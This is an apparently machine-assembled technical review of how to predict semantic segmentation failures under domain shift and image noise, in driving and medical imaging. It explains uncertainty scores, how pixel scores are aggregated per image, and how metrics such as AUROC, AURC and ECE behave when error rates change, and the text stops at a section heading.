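# Predicting segmentation failures at test time under domain shift and input noise

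## What does it mean to predict a segmentation failure at test time?

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed set of classes. In a driving system, the classes include road, pavement, car, person and sky, and planning software uses the labelled image to work out where the vehicle may go. In medicine, the image is often a three-dimensional scan made of voxels instead of pixels, and the classes are organs or tumours. A hospital may use the result to measure a tumour's volume or plan radiotherapy. Neural networks segment images well when these are similar to their training images, but often do less well on others. Failure prediction means trying to find their mistakes while the system is running, when there is no correct segmentation to compare against.

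For each pixel, a segmentation network computes one number $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and the class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label. During development, researchers compare these labels with the ground truth, a reference labelling that human annotators have usually drawn or corrected. In use there is no ground truth, only the image, the network and its probabilities. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) examines whether uncertainty scores can show which pixels to distrust when the user has an existing network and cannot retrain it. An uncertainty score is a number that can be computed without ground truth and should be higher where the network is wrong.

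One of their experiments will serve as a running example. Some and Namboodiri ran networks trained on Cityscapes on the Dark Zurich dataset. Cityscapes contains daytime dashcam images from German cities, with 19 evaluation classes and 500 validation images of 2048 by 1024 pixels, so each image has about two million labels. Dark Zurich is a similar collection taken in Zurich at night, with only 50 validation images. Because annotators had labelled the night images too, the researchers could check afterwards whether the scores had indicated where the errors were, which a car driving at night cannot do because it has no labels for what it sees.

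Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) provide a medical counterpart in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*. They trained networks to outline parts of the heart on MRI scans from one scanner manufacturer, then tested them on 60 more images from that manufacturer and 390 from three others.

### What counts as a failure

The smallest possible segmentation failure is a single pixel whose label doesn't match the ground truth. Pixel failures are easy to define and count, but they vary greatly in importance. When Some and Namboodiri mapped the errors of three quite different networks on Cityscapes, many of the wrong pixels lay along the edges of objects, where even a person would struggle to say which side a pixel belongs to. But a network could also miss a pedestrian entirely and still get 99% of the pixels right, because a pedestrian 60 pixels wide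 and 150 tall covers less than half a percent of a Cityscapes image.

A predicted segment is a connected patch of pixels that share a predicted label, which makes it closer to an object than a single pixel is. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) counts a segment as a failure if it does not touch any true region of its class, meaning that its intersection over union (IoU) is zero. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together. Such failures are more common than the usual accuracy figures suggest. The stronger of two networks had a mean IoU over the classes (mIoU) of 0.80 on the Cityscapes validation images, yet 11,331 of its 45,194 segments, a quarter, overlapped nothing of the right class. For the weaker network, with an mIoU of 0.62, the share was 42%. This definition covers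 objects that the network falsely predicted but not objects that it missed, because a missed object has no predicted segment to judge.

For a whole image or scan, or for one organ within it, overlap is a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a segmentation counts as failed. Medical researchers mostly measure overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which segments 126 anatomical structures across several kinds of scan, counts a structure as failed when its Dice is below 0.7 and repeats the analysis at 0.5. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024) uses a stricter Dice threshold of 0.8 for slices of cardiac MRI, but counts a slice as failed only if the predicted and true surfaces are also more than 2 mm apart on average. A slice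 with a Dice of 0.75 and a surface error of 1.5 mm would therefore pass.

Zenk and colleagues are wary of such cut-offs. A threshold throws information away unless the application supplies a natural one or the researcher knows how much human annotators differ, so they use one minus the Dice score as a continuous measure of how bad a segmentation is. They argue more firmly that failure should be predicted for the whole scan, because somebody has to decide whether its segmentation goes forward to the next step or gets rejected. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty methods, also doubt that handing individual pixels to a human makes much practical sense. Predicting failure for the whole image seems right for a hospital archive, but less obviously so for a moving car, where no one can inspect the frame and one bad region may matter while the rest of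 the image is still useful. Zenk and colleagues themselves allow that pixel-level prediction may be worthwhile when parts of an output are useful on their own.

### Domain shift, corruption and unknown objects

Images in use can differ from training images in several ways, and the literature often runs these together under the heading of "out-of-distribution" data.

Under domain shift, the kind of image changes, such as from day to night or from one scanner to another, but the classes stay the same. Dark Zurich has the same classes as Cityscapes, so every evaluated pixel has a correct label that a network trained on Cityscapes could in principle have predicted.

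A corruption is a controlled degradation that a researcher adds to an image, such as Gaussian noise or blur, usually at graded strengths. The correct labels stay the same. *IMPACT-Seg* uses 955 ordinary CT volumes to simulate the cone-beam CT scans that a radiotherapy machine's own imager produces, with noise, scatter, breathing motion and other artefacts of varying severity. Each simulated scan inherits its source's labels voxel by voxel, so any loss of accuracy comes from the change in appearance alone. A loss of accuracy between day and night images of a city is harder to attribute, because the traffic, the streets and the camera may all have changed along with the light.

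Objects of unknown classes pose a separate problem. If a sofa is lying on the road and the network has no class for sofas, every label it can give is wrong, so the sensible aim is to find the sofa. Researchers call this anomaly segmentation, the subject of works such as *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022). *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026), a large comparison of uncertainty methods on driving scenes, tests for it with pairs of images that differ only by one added object, and separately measures whether the scores identify images that the network has segmented badly. The distinction between anomaly segmentation and domain shift is not always clear. In one of the test sets assembled for *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on drone photographs of maize and weeds is tested on weed species absent from its training data.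 This counts as domain shift because "weed" is still the right label.

A network can succeed on images unlike its training data and fail on images just like them, so detecting an unusual image is different from detecting a wrong output. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) centers on this distinction, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts it for monitoring vision-based aircraft landing. Zenk and colleagues give the example of a hospital that starts using a network trained elsewhere. All of the hospital's scans are technically out of distribution, but perhaps only a few of the segmentations are bad. An alarm that goes off for every scan would correctly detect the shift, but it wouldn't help the radiologist find the bad segmentations.

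### Scores from a single prediction

The cheapest scores use only the softmax probabilities of one ordinary run of the network. Write $p_{(1)}$ for the highest probability at a pixel and $p_{(2)}$ for the second highest. Then the top-probability score, the margin score and the entropy are

$$u_{\text{top}} = 1 - p_{(1)}, \qquad u_{\text{margin}} = 1 - \left(p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}\right), \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

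Suppose a pixel has probabilities 0.5 for road, 0.4 for pavement and 0.1 for grass. Its top-probability score is 0.5. The margin between the two leading classes is 0.1, and the margin score is one minus that margin, or 0.9. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.94 nats.

If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the top-probability score is still 0.5, but the margin score drops to 0.75 and the entropy rises to 1.04 nats. The original pixel is therefore more uncertain according to the margin score, while the altered pixel is more uncertain according to entropy. The rankings differ because the margin depends only on the gap between the two highest probabilities, whereas entropy depends on how widely the probability is spread over all the classes. With only two classes, the three scores always rank pixels in the same order.

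Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and its maximum, $\log K$, grows with the number of classes, $K$. Both Rottmann and colleagues and *IMPACT-Seg* therefore divide entropy by $\log K$ to get a number between 0 and 1. This number still depends on how many classes there are. For example, three probabilities that give 0.86 in a three-class problem give 0.32 in a 19-class problem where the other 16 classes have zero probability.

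Networks also differ in their overall confidence. Some and Namboodiri found that OneFormer, one of their transformer networks, gave high entropy over most of a Cityscapes image, including the large parts it had labelled correctly, though the highest values still coincided well with the errors. A failure predictor mainly needs a score that ranks wrong outputs above right ones. Because a value that indicates an error in one network may be normal in another, the alarm threshold has to be set for each system.

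None of these scores can flag a confident mistake. If a network gives a pixel a probability of 0.99 for road and 0.01 for person, and the pixel belongs to a person, the three scores are 0.01, 0.02 and about 0.06 nats, the same as if the pixel were road.

### Scores from repeated predictions

One approach is to obtain several predictions for the same image and check whether they differ. There are several ways to do this.

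Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass over the same image gives a slightly different output. Zenk and colleagues used ten passes for most of their datasets. The method requires no extra training, but it works only for networks that already have dropout layers.

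An ensemble consists of several models trained separately, for instance from different random starting points or on different portions of the data. (Smith and Ferrie use the word more broadly, for any method that yields several predictions.) Ensembles take a long time to train. For *IMPACT-Seg*, training one model on a single graphics card took about six days for the lighter version and nine for the fully three-dimensional one, and an ensemble needs five models.

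Test-time augmentation runs a single model on altered copies of the image, such as flipped or rescaled ones, then reverses the alterations in the outputs so that the pixels line up. Many segmentation systems already average predictions over several image sizes to gain accuracy, so obtaining the differences between those predictions takes almost no extra computation. For video, Smith and Ferrie also try using the predictions for earlier frames, which they shift to match the current frame by estimating how each pixel has moved.

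Finally, one can add a very small amount of random noise to the image several times and see where the labels change. This is one of Some and Namboodiri's methods. The user adds this noise deliberately as a probe, whereas noise as a corruption is already present in the image.

Given $N$ predictions, let $p_k^i$ be the probability of class $k$ in the $i$-th one and $\bar p_k$ the average over all $N$. The three single-prediction scores carry over at once, with $\bar p_k$ in place of $p_k$. Two further scores measure how much the predictions differ:

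$$\sigma_k^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_k^i - \bar p_k\right)^2, \qquad \text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p^i)$$

Each class has its own variance $\sigma_k^2$, and Some and Namboodiri reduce these to one number per pixel by taking the average or the maximum over the classes. MI, the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. It is also called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because its inventors wanted a rule for choosing which examples to have labelled next.

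Two models that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for two classes have the same average output, (0.5, 0.5), as two models that both output (0.5, 0.5). The entropy of the average is therefore 0.69 nats in both cases and can't be used to distinguish them. Mutual information distinguishes them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual outputs, which is 0.33 nats in the first case and 0.69 nats in the second. The result is about 0.37 nats in the first case, calculated from unrounded values, and 0 in the second. The variance also differs, at 0.16 in the first case and 0 in the second.

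Kahl and colleagues write the entropy of the average prediction as the sum of the mutual information and the average entropy. In a common interpretation, the average entropy is supposed to capture ambiguity in the image itself, such as a blurred edge that no amount of training would sharpen, while the mutual information captures uncertainty that more training data could reduce. When they tested this division, it held up on artificial scans of spheres and cubes but only partly on lung scans and street scenes. The division may not matter much for predicting failures, since an error can come from either source and the entropy of the average covers both.

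Models that have all learned the same mistake will agree with each other. If five models each give 0.99 to the wrong class, the mutual information is zero, so repeating the prediction does not help detect the error.

A cruder measure ignores the probabilities and compares only the models' predicted labels. For each voxel, *IMPACT-Seg* calculates the share of its five models whose label differs from the most common one, so the score can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Another option is to measure the average Dice overlap between the models' whole segmentations instead of scoring individual pixels.

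### From pixel scores to one score per image

Everything else above produces a map with one score per pixel. To decide whether to accept an image or scan, someone has to reduce that map to a single number, most obviously the mean over all pixels. But the mean can rise simply because the object is big, as Zenk and colleagues and Kahl and colleagues both point out. Large objects have long outlines, and networks tend to be uncertain along outlines even when the segmentation is fine, partly because annotators themselves place them slightly differently.

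An invented example shows how badly this can fail. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the network correctly labels a square tumour 40 pixels on a side, with an uncertainty of 0.5 along its one-pixel outline and 0 everywhere else. In another image of the same size, the network wrongly labels a square 10 pixels on a side as tumour, with an uncertainty of 0.5 throughout that square.

| | Large square, correct | Small square, wrong |
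|---|---|---|
| Uncertain pixels | 156 | 100 |
| Mean over the image | 0.0078 | 0.0050 |
| Highest mean in any 10 × 10 patch | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| Mean over the predicted mask | 0.049 | 0.50 |

The plain mean wrongly gives the correct segmentation a higher uncertainty score than the wrong one, while the scores in the two other rows order them correctly by a wide margin. The patch maximum is the highest average score in any position of a small window that slides across the map, so a large area of low uncertainty doesn't dilute a compact patch of high uncertainty. The mean over the predicted mask includes only the pixels that the network has assigned to the object, which excludes the background. With several classes, one can compute this mean for each class and then average the results, weighting the classes equally or by area. In tests by Guarino and colleagues on ten datasets, including street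 scenes and medical images, the plain mean ranked lowest for detecting failures.

The alternatives also have problems. Guarino and colleagues note that averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold can produce a score that falls as uncertainty rises. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, one pixel has an uncertainty of 0.9 and all the others have 0.25. The score is 0.9, because only the first pixel counts. If noise raises the others to 0.35, they pass the threshold and the score falls to about 0.35, although no pixel has become more certain. This rule is probably a poor choice for tracking how a score changes as an image gets noisier.

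A more basic limit of averaging uncertainty over the predicted mask is that it gives no score when the network misses an organ entirely, because there are no pixels to average. In the tests of *IMPACT-Seg* on outside CT and MRI scans, this happened to 75 structures with the lighter network and 88 with the three-dimensional one. *IMPACT-Seg* reports these separately as failures that its scores could not detect. One way around this is to count uncertainty outside the mask as well. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* does so by estimating a Dice score from the entropy map, treating the certain part of the mask as correctly labelled tissue, the uncertain part as tissue labelled by mistake, and any uncertainty outside the mask as tissue the network missed. Even this estimate cannot detect a missed organ if the network confidently labelled all of it as background, because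 the entropy there is also close to zero.

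## How is a failure predictor graded when the error rate changes?

Researchers grade an uncertainty score on images with ground truth by checking how well it picks out the errors. Grades from day and night images are hard to compare because a network trained on daytime streets makes many more mistakes at night, and several of the usual measures change with the error rate even when the score separates errors from correct pixels equally well.

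### One threshold, two error rates

The simplest detector flags every pixel whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of errors that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct pixels that it flags. Together they describe how well the score orders pixels, judged at that threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are errors, and it mixes the ordering with the segmentation's accuracy. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and error rate $\pi$,

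$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A hypothetical detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct pixels in each of two 100,000-pixel images.

| | 5% error rate | 50% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 4,000 of 5,000 | 40,000 of 50,000 |
| Correct pixels flagged | 19,000 of 95,000 | 10,000 of 50,000 |
| Precision | 17% | 80% |
| Lift | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Error rate among unflagged pixels | 1.3% | 20% |

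Precision rises from 17% to 80% only because the second image has a higher error rate. The detector discriminates equally well in both. A flag multiplies the odds that a pixel is wrong by $r/f$, which is 4 in both images, so the odds go from 1:19 to 4:19 in the first image and from 1:1 to 4:1 in the second.

Lift is precision divided by the error rate $\pi$, so flagging pixels at random has a lift of 1. It also equals recall divided by the share of pixels flagged, which in the first image is 0.8/0.23, or about 3.5. Lift helps check whether a high precision only reflects a high error rate, but it overcorrects because it can't exceed $1/\pi$. This limit is 20 in the first image and only 2 in the second, so the fall in lift from 3.5 to 1.6 doesn't mean that the detector got worse.

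The error rate among unflagged pixels probably matters most to people who use the output. In the second image, one in five unflagged labels is wrong, even though the detector's recall is still 80%. Like precision, this error rate depends on both the detector and the segmentation.

### Measures that cover every threshold

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct pixel, with ties counting half:

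$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{error}} > u_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u_{\text{error}} = u_{\text{correct}})$$

AUROC measures only how the scores order the pixels, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on the error rate, as long as the score distributions for errors and for correct pixels each stay the same.

A random score gets an AUROC of 0.5 at any error rate, so AUROC is not always close to 100% when correct predictions greatly outnumber errors, contrary to a warning in the thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022). But a detector with a good AUROC can still have poor precision when errors are rare. At a 1% error rate, a detector that catches 90% of errors and flags only 10% of correct pixels has a precision of 8%.

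The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95, is the share of correct pixels that a detector must flag to catch 95% of the errors. It also measures ordering, but only at a demanding threshold, so the last few hard-to-find errors affect it heavily. Some researchers, including Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, instead count correct pixels as the positives, which makes FPR@95 the share of errors that a user accepts while accepting 95% of correct pixels. Swapping the two classes and reversing the score does not change AUROC, but it generally changes FPR@95.

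The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. When errors are the positives, the area under it (AUPR-Error) depends on the network's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks errors above correct predictions, because a random score gets an area equal to the error rate. In the BRAVO results, a small network with an mIoU of 66.5% had an AUPR-Error of 45.1%, while a larger version with an mIoU of 77.6% had 39.3%, though its AUROC was slightly higher. The team that submitted both networks suggested that the more accurate one may have scored lower simply because its errors were rarer.

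The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on how it is calculated. The usual choice, average precision, averages the precision at each error in the ranking. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines can overestimate the area. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that this method gives a constant score an area of (1 + error rate)/2. At a 5% error rate, a score with the same value at every pixel would get 0.525 instead of 0.05.

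### Rejecting the least certain outputs

Another way to grade a score is to reject the most uncertain outputs first and measure the error in the rest. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted, and risk is their error rate. For whole scans, Kahl and colleagues use one minus the Dice score as the risk.

Suppose a network gives ten outputs, and the first, third and sixth most uncertain are wrong.

| Outputs rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
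|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk among accepted outputs | 30% | 22% | 25% | 14% | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Errors left, perfect ordering | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors left, random ordering (average) | 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. Here the average of the ten risks, from no rejections to nine, is 0.128.

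The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares the score's curve with two others. One comes from an oracle that rejects every error before any correct output, and the other from random rejection. In the version used by *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) and *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), the correct answer replaces each rejected output, as if a person had fixed it. The curve therefore shows the errors left as a share of all ten outputs. With $A$ for the area under each curve,

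$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{score}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{oracle}}} = \frac{0.150 - 0.085}{0.150 - 0.045} \approx 0.62$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and a PRR of 0 is no better than random. A negative value means the score tends to be higher for correct outputs than for errors.

PRR measures ordering, and when each output is either right or wrong, this version of PRR equals $2\,\text{AUROC} - 1$. In the example, errors outrank correct outputs in 17 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81, and the PRR is again $2 \times 17/21 - 1 = 0.62$. Reporting both for pixels adds nothing because each pixel is either right or wrong, but PRR also works for a graded risk such as one minus Dice.

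Other authors calculate PRR from the accepted outputs alone. Random rejection then gives a flat line on average, whereas in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) it gives a falling one. This version raises the PRR of the same ten outputs to 0.73. *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50% rejection so that extreme rejection can't inflate the quality of the remaining outputs, and this lowers the ratio in the example to about 0.45. PRRs from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version of the metric.

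### Why AURC favours the more accurate network

Now suppose a second network makes only one error in ten outputs, and that error is the sixth most uncertain.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 10% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| PRR, rejected outputs corrected (higher is better) | 0.62 | −0.11 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.085 |

The second network ranks its outputs worse than chance but still has the better AURC because it makes fewer errors. For this reason, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) used PRR to grade driving networks.

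Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, think a measure should combine accuracy with ordering. The goal is to avoid undetected failures, and a system can do that either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them, so someone choosing a system to buy should want a measure that rewards both. However, such a measure is poor for finding out whether the score still points to the errors after a shift.

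Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. In a set of ten outputs, moving an error from the sixth most uncertain place to the least uncertain makes its contribution to AURC about 3.5 times larger. A confident error stays in the accepted set as that set shrinks, and if it is the only output left, the risk is 100%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they found that AURC ranked one method above another that was both more accurate and better at ordering its outputs by confidence. The cause was a few confident failures on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This is a worry for segmentation too, since the ground truth along object edges is often debatable.

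They propose to average the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, which gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). For right-or-wrong outputs with accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the part of the score due to imperfect ordering, and the second is what would remain if the ordering were perfect. The two example networks get 0.085 and 0.055, so the second network still scores better, but we can now see why from the two terms. In practice, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of six image-classification datasets.

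The excess AURC is the score's AURC minus the oracle's. It is meant to remove the effect of accuracy but doesn't fully do so. With many outputs, random ordering has an excess AURC of about 0.05 at a 5% error rate and 0.35 at a 50% error rate, so a random score looks about seven times worse on the harder images. Kahl and colleagues use excess AURC only as an extra check, among methods with similar Dice scores. One network's day and night results would not have similar Dice scores.

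### Is the stated confidence honest?

A network is calibrated if, among all the pixels to which it gives a top probability of 0.9, about 90% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts pixels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ pixels:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

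ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, but not how well confidence ranks correct pixels above errors. A network that gives every pixel a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't distinguish errors from correct pixels. Conversely, a network with a confidence of 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong has a perfect AUROC, but its ECE is about 0.49 at a 50% error rate. In the BRAVO results, two entries had AUROCs of 92.5% and 92.3% but ECEs of 52.7% and 1.8%.

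A rising error rate pushes expected calibration error (ECE) up unless confidence falls with it. If mean confidence stays at 95% while accuracy drops to 50%, ECE must be at least 45 percentage points. Large areas of easy background can also dominate ECE, because it weights each bin by its number of pixels. To avoid this, Kahl and colleagues chose the average calibration error, which weights all occupied bins equally. The binning method seems to matter less. De Jorge and colleagues got almost identical results with equally wide bins, equally full bins and a measure without bins.

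### Pooling pixels or averaging over images

Researchers can pool the pixels from all test images and calculate one AUROC, or calculate an AUROC for each image and average them. The two results can differ greatly.

For example, a day image might have 5 errors among 100 pixels and a night image 50 errors among 100. If the score is 0.1 at every day pixel and 0.6 at every night pixel, it can't separate errors from correct pixels within either image, so both AUROCs are 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.78, because most of the errors are in the night image, where all the scores are high. The score identifies the harder image, which may be useful, but a car couldn't use it to decide which part of the image to distrust.

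Pooling can also make a good predictor look poor. Suppose correct pixels score 0.4 by day and 0.1 by night, while errors score 0.6 by day and 0.3 by night. Each image has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.40 because every night error scores below every correct day pixel.

Pooling pixels across images is the right test if one threshold has to serve for all the images, while averaging over images is the right test of whether the score locates errors within an image. However, AUROC is undefined for an image without errors, and the average gives an image with three wrong pixels as much weight as one with a million. For both methods, the margin of error should be estimated by resampling whole images, because neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together. Dark Zurich's 50 validation images are therefore a small sample, even though they contain many pixels.

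Pooling can also make calibration look better than it is. Suppose a network's confidence is 0.8, but its accuracy is 90% on one group of images and 70% on another group of the same size. The ECE is 0.1 on each group but zero when they are pooled. If recalibration leaves the network overconfident by 5 points on both groups, each group's ECE halves, but the pooled ECE rises to 0.05. De Jorge and colleagues use a similar example to prove that pooling can hide miscalibration.

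### What makes a comparison fair

The ValUES framework of Kahl and colleagues sets three requirements for testing an uncertainty method. First, researchers who claim that a score isolates one kind of uncertainty have to check it against an explicit reference. They need labels from several annotators to test a score for ambiguity in the image, and images with a known shift to test a score for gaps in what the network has learned.

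Second, researchers have to examine each component of a method: the network, the way it produces predictions, the pixel score and the rule that reduces a map to one number. Kahl and colleagues criticise a comparison in which a new score needed no such rule while all its competitors used the plain mean. Readers could not tell whether any advantage came from the new score or from the competitors' use of the mean.

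Third, Kahl and colleagues want tests on all the relevant uses, which they list as detecting shifted images, choosing images to label, detecting failures, calibration and representing ambiguity. One type of network in their study was the best at representing disagreement between annotators but fell short at detecting failures. This requirement makes most sense for someone who proposes a general method. A hospital that only wants to catch bad segmentations could reasonably skip most of the list, but it should still grade familiar and shifted scans separately, as they do for failure detection and calibration.

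Researchers also disagree about whether AUROC can be used to compare different networks. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that such comparisons are invalid because each network makes different errors, so each AUROC is measured on a different detection problem. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) adds that AUROC can give a better score to a less accurate network, and recommends AURC instead. However, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy over 523 image classifiers, and the classifier with the best AUROC was also the fourth most accurate.

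That is good evidence that bad networks don't systematically get higher AUROCs. It doesn't answer the first objection, which seems to apply to a change of domain as well. A network may be wrong mostly along edges by day but mislabel whole stretches of road at night. If its AUROC falls, the night errors are harder to find than the day errors were, but they are also partly different errors. The fall is still meaningful, as long as readers don't treat it as a change in performance on the same test.

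Smith and Ferrie account for differences between networks by dividing each result by the same network's result when run only once. This ratio shows what repeated predictions add, but it can hide a serious decline because both numbers may get worse together. Under shift, their absolute results collapsed while the relative ones varied no more than usual.

### What to report for source and target

A comparison of Cityscapes with Dark Zurich should start with the error rate and mIoU in each domain, since the other numbers are hard to interpret without them. The best measure of ordering is AUROC averaged over images, reported alongside the pooled AUROC for each domain. Pooling day and night images would mostly test whether the score separates night from day.

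To use a failure predictor in practice, readers also need its recall, false positive rate, precision and lift, and the error rate among unflagged pixels, all measured at a threshold chosen without the night labels. ECE should be reported in a separate column for each domain. AURC or AUGRC is worth adding when readers are choosing which whole system to deploy.

Papers often give only some of these. If precision $p$, recall $r$ and the error rate $\pi$ are there, a reader can still recover the false positive rate:

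$$f = \frac{r\pi(1-p)}{p(1-\pi)}$$

For the detector at the start of this section, it comes out at 20% in both images.

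## How do the scores decline as noise, blur or darkness increases?

Comparing day images with night images covers only two levels of darkness. In a graded test, researchers degrade one set of images by increasing amounts and keep the original labels. They can then compare the decline in the network's accuracy with the decline in the uncertainty score's ability to rank wrong pixels above correct ones.

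If segmentation accuracy drops while the ranking holds, a system can still pass its worst outputs to a person. If the ranking fails first, the flags become unreliable while the segmentation still looks good enough to use.

### Gaussian noise on street images

Some and Namboodiri added Gaussian noise to the Cityscapes validation images with standard deviations of 5, 10, 25 and 50, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. They ran both a large version of OneFormer and DRN D-22, a small convolutional network, on the noisy images. The table shows how well the entropy of a single prediction ranked the errors, averaged over images. The error rates are calculated from the precision, recall and share of flagged pixels that they report.

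| Noise | DRN error rate | DRN AUROC | OneFormer error rate | OneFormer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.934 | 3.2% | 0.857 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.873 | 3.4% | 0.850 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.793 | 3.8% | 0.843 |
| 25 | 59% | 0.704 | 5.1% | 0.817 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.621 | 8.7% | 0.754 |

(One of their tables gives OneFormer's clean AUROC as 0.860, but the others have 0.857, so two digits probably changed places.)

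The noise that Some and Namboodiri add as a probe is far weaker, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on normalised pixel values, which is probably about half a brightness level out of 255. On clean images, the noise changed neither DRN's error rate nor its entropy AUROC.

On clean images, DRN's entropy predicted errors better than OneFormer's, but from a standard deviation of 10 onwards it predicted them worse. When AUROC is calculated on all pixels pooled together, however, DRN stays ahead, falling from 0.921 to 0.643 while OneFormer falls from 0.709 to 0.638. OneFormer's low pooled values suggest that its overall entropy varies a lot between images. With the margin score instead of entropy, OneFormer overtakes DRN at a standard deviation of 10 even on pooled pixels, by 0.790 to 0.774.

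OneFormer's entropy curve is flatter because the same noise does less damage to its segmentation. Even at the strongest noise, OneFormer mislabels fewer pixels than DRN does at the weakest. From clean images to noise with a standard deviation of 50, OneFormer's error rate rose by 5.5 points and its entropy AUROC fell by 0.10. DRN's error rate rose by about 6 points at a standard deviation of only 5, and its entropy AUROC fell by 0.06. With the margin score, both AUROCs fell by 0.07. For a similar loss of accuracy, then, OneFormer's ranking held up no better than DRN's.

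Calibration on clean images did not predict these declines. DRN's ECE, averaged over images, rose from 0.018 without noise to 0.557 at the strongest noise. OneFormer's was 0.838 on clean images because its confidence was far too low, and it fell slightly to 0.777 with noise as its accuracy dropped towards its confidence. Choosing the network with the better calibration on clean images would have meant choosing DRN, which performed very badly under strong noise.

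### High precision from nearly useless flags

To turn entropy into flags, Some and Namboodiri set a separate threshold for each image. They try evenly spaced thresholds and choose the one at which the share of flagged pixels changes most. They conclude that this rule gets better as noise increases, with higher precision and recall. For DRN, with all pixels pooled, it gives these results:

| Noise | None | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
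|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels flagged | 29% | 39% | 59% | 87% | 87% |
| Recall | 95% | 89% | 89% | 96% | 88% |
| Precision | 18% | 26% | 40% | 65% | 84% |
| Lift | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Error rate among unflagged pixels | 0.4% | 2% | 7% | 17% | 74% |

Precision rises only because more of the pixels are wrong. Recall stays high because the rule flags most of the image, reaching 87% at the strongest noise. At that level it flags 88% of the wrong pixels but also 81% of the correct ones, which is hardly better than flagging the same share of pixels at random. As the bottom row shows, a user who trusted the unflagged pixels would be right about almost all of them on clean images but wrong about three quarters of them at the strongest noise.

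OneFormer's flags remain useful at higher noise levels. At a noise standard deviation of 50, the rule flags 31% of its pixels and catches 69% of its errors, a lift of 2.2. Of the unflagged pixels, 3.9% are wrong, compared with 0.7% on clean images.

### Darkness in a simulator, and scores from a single pass

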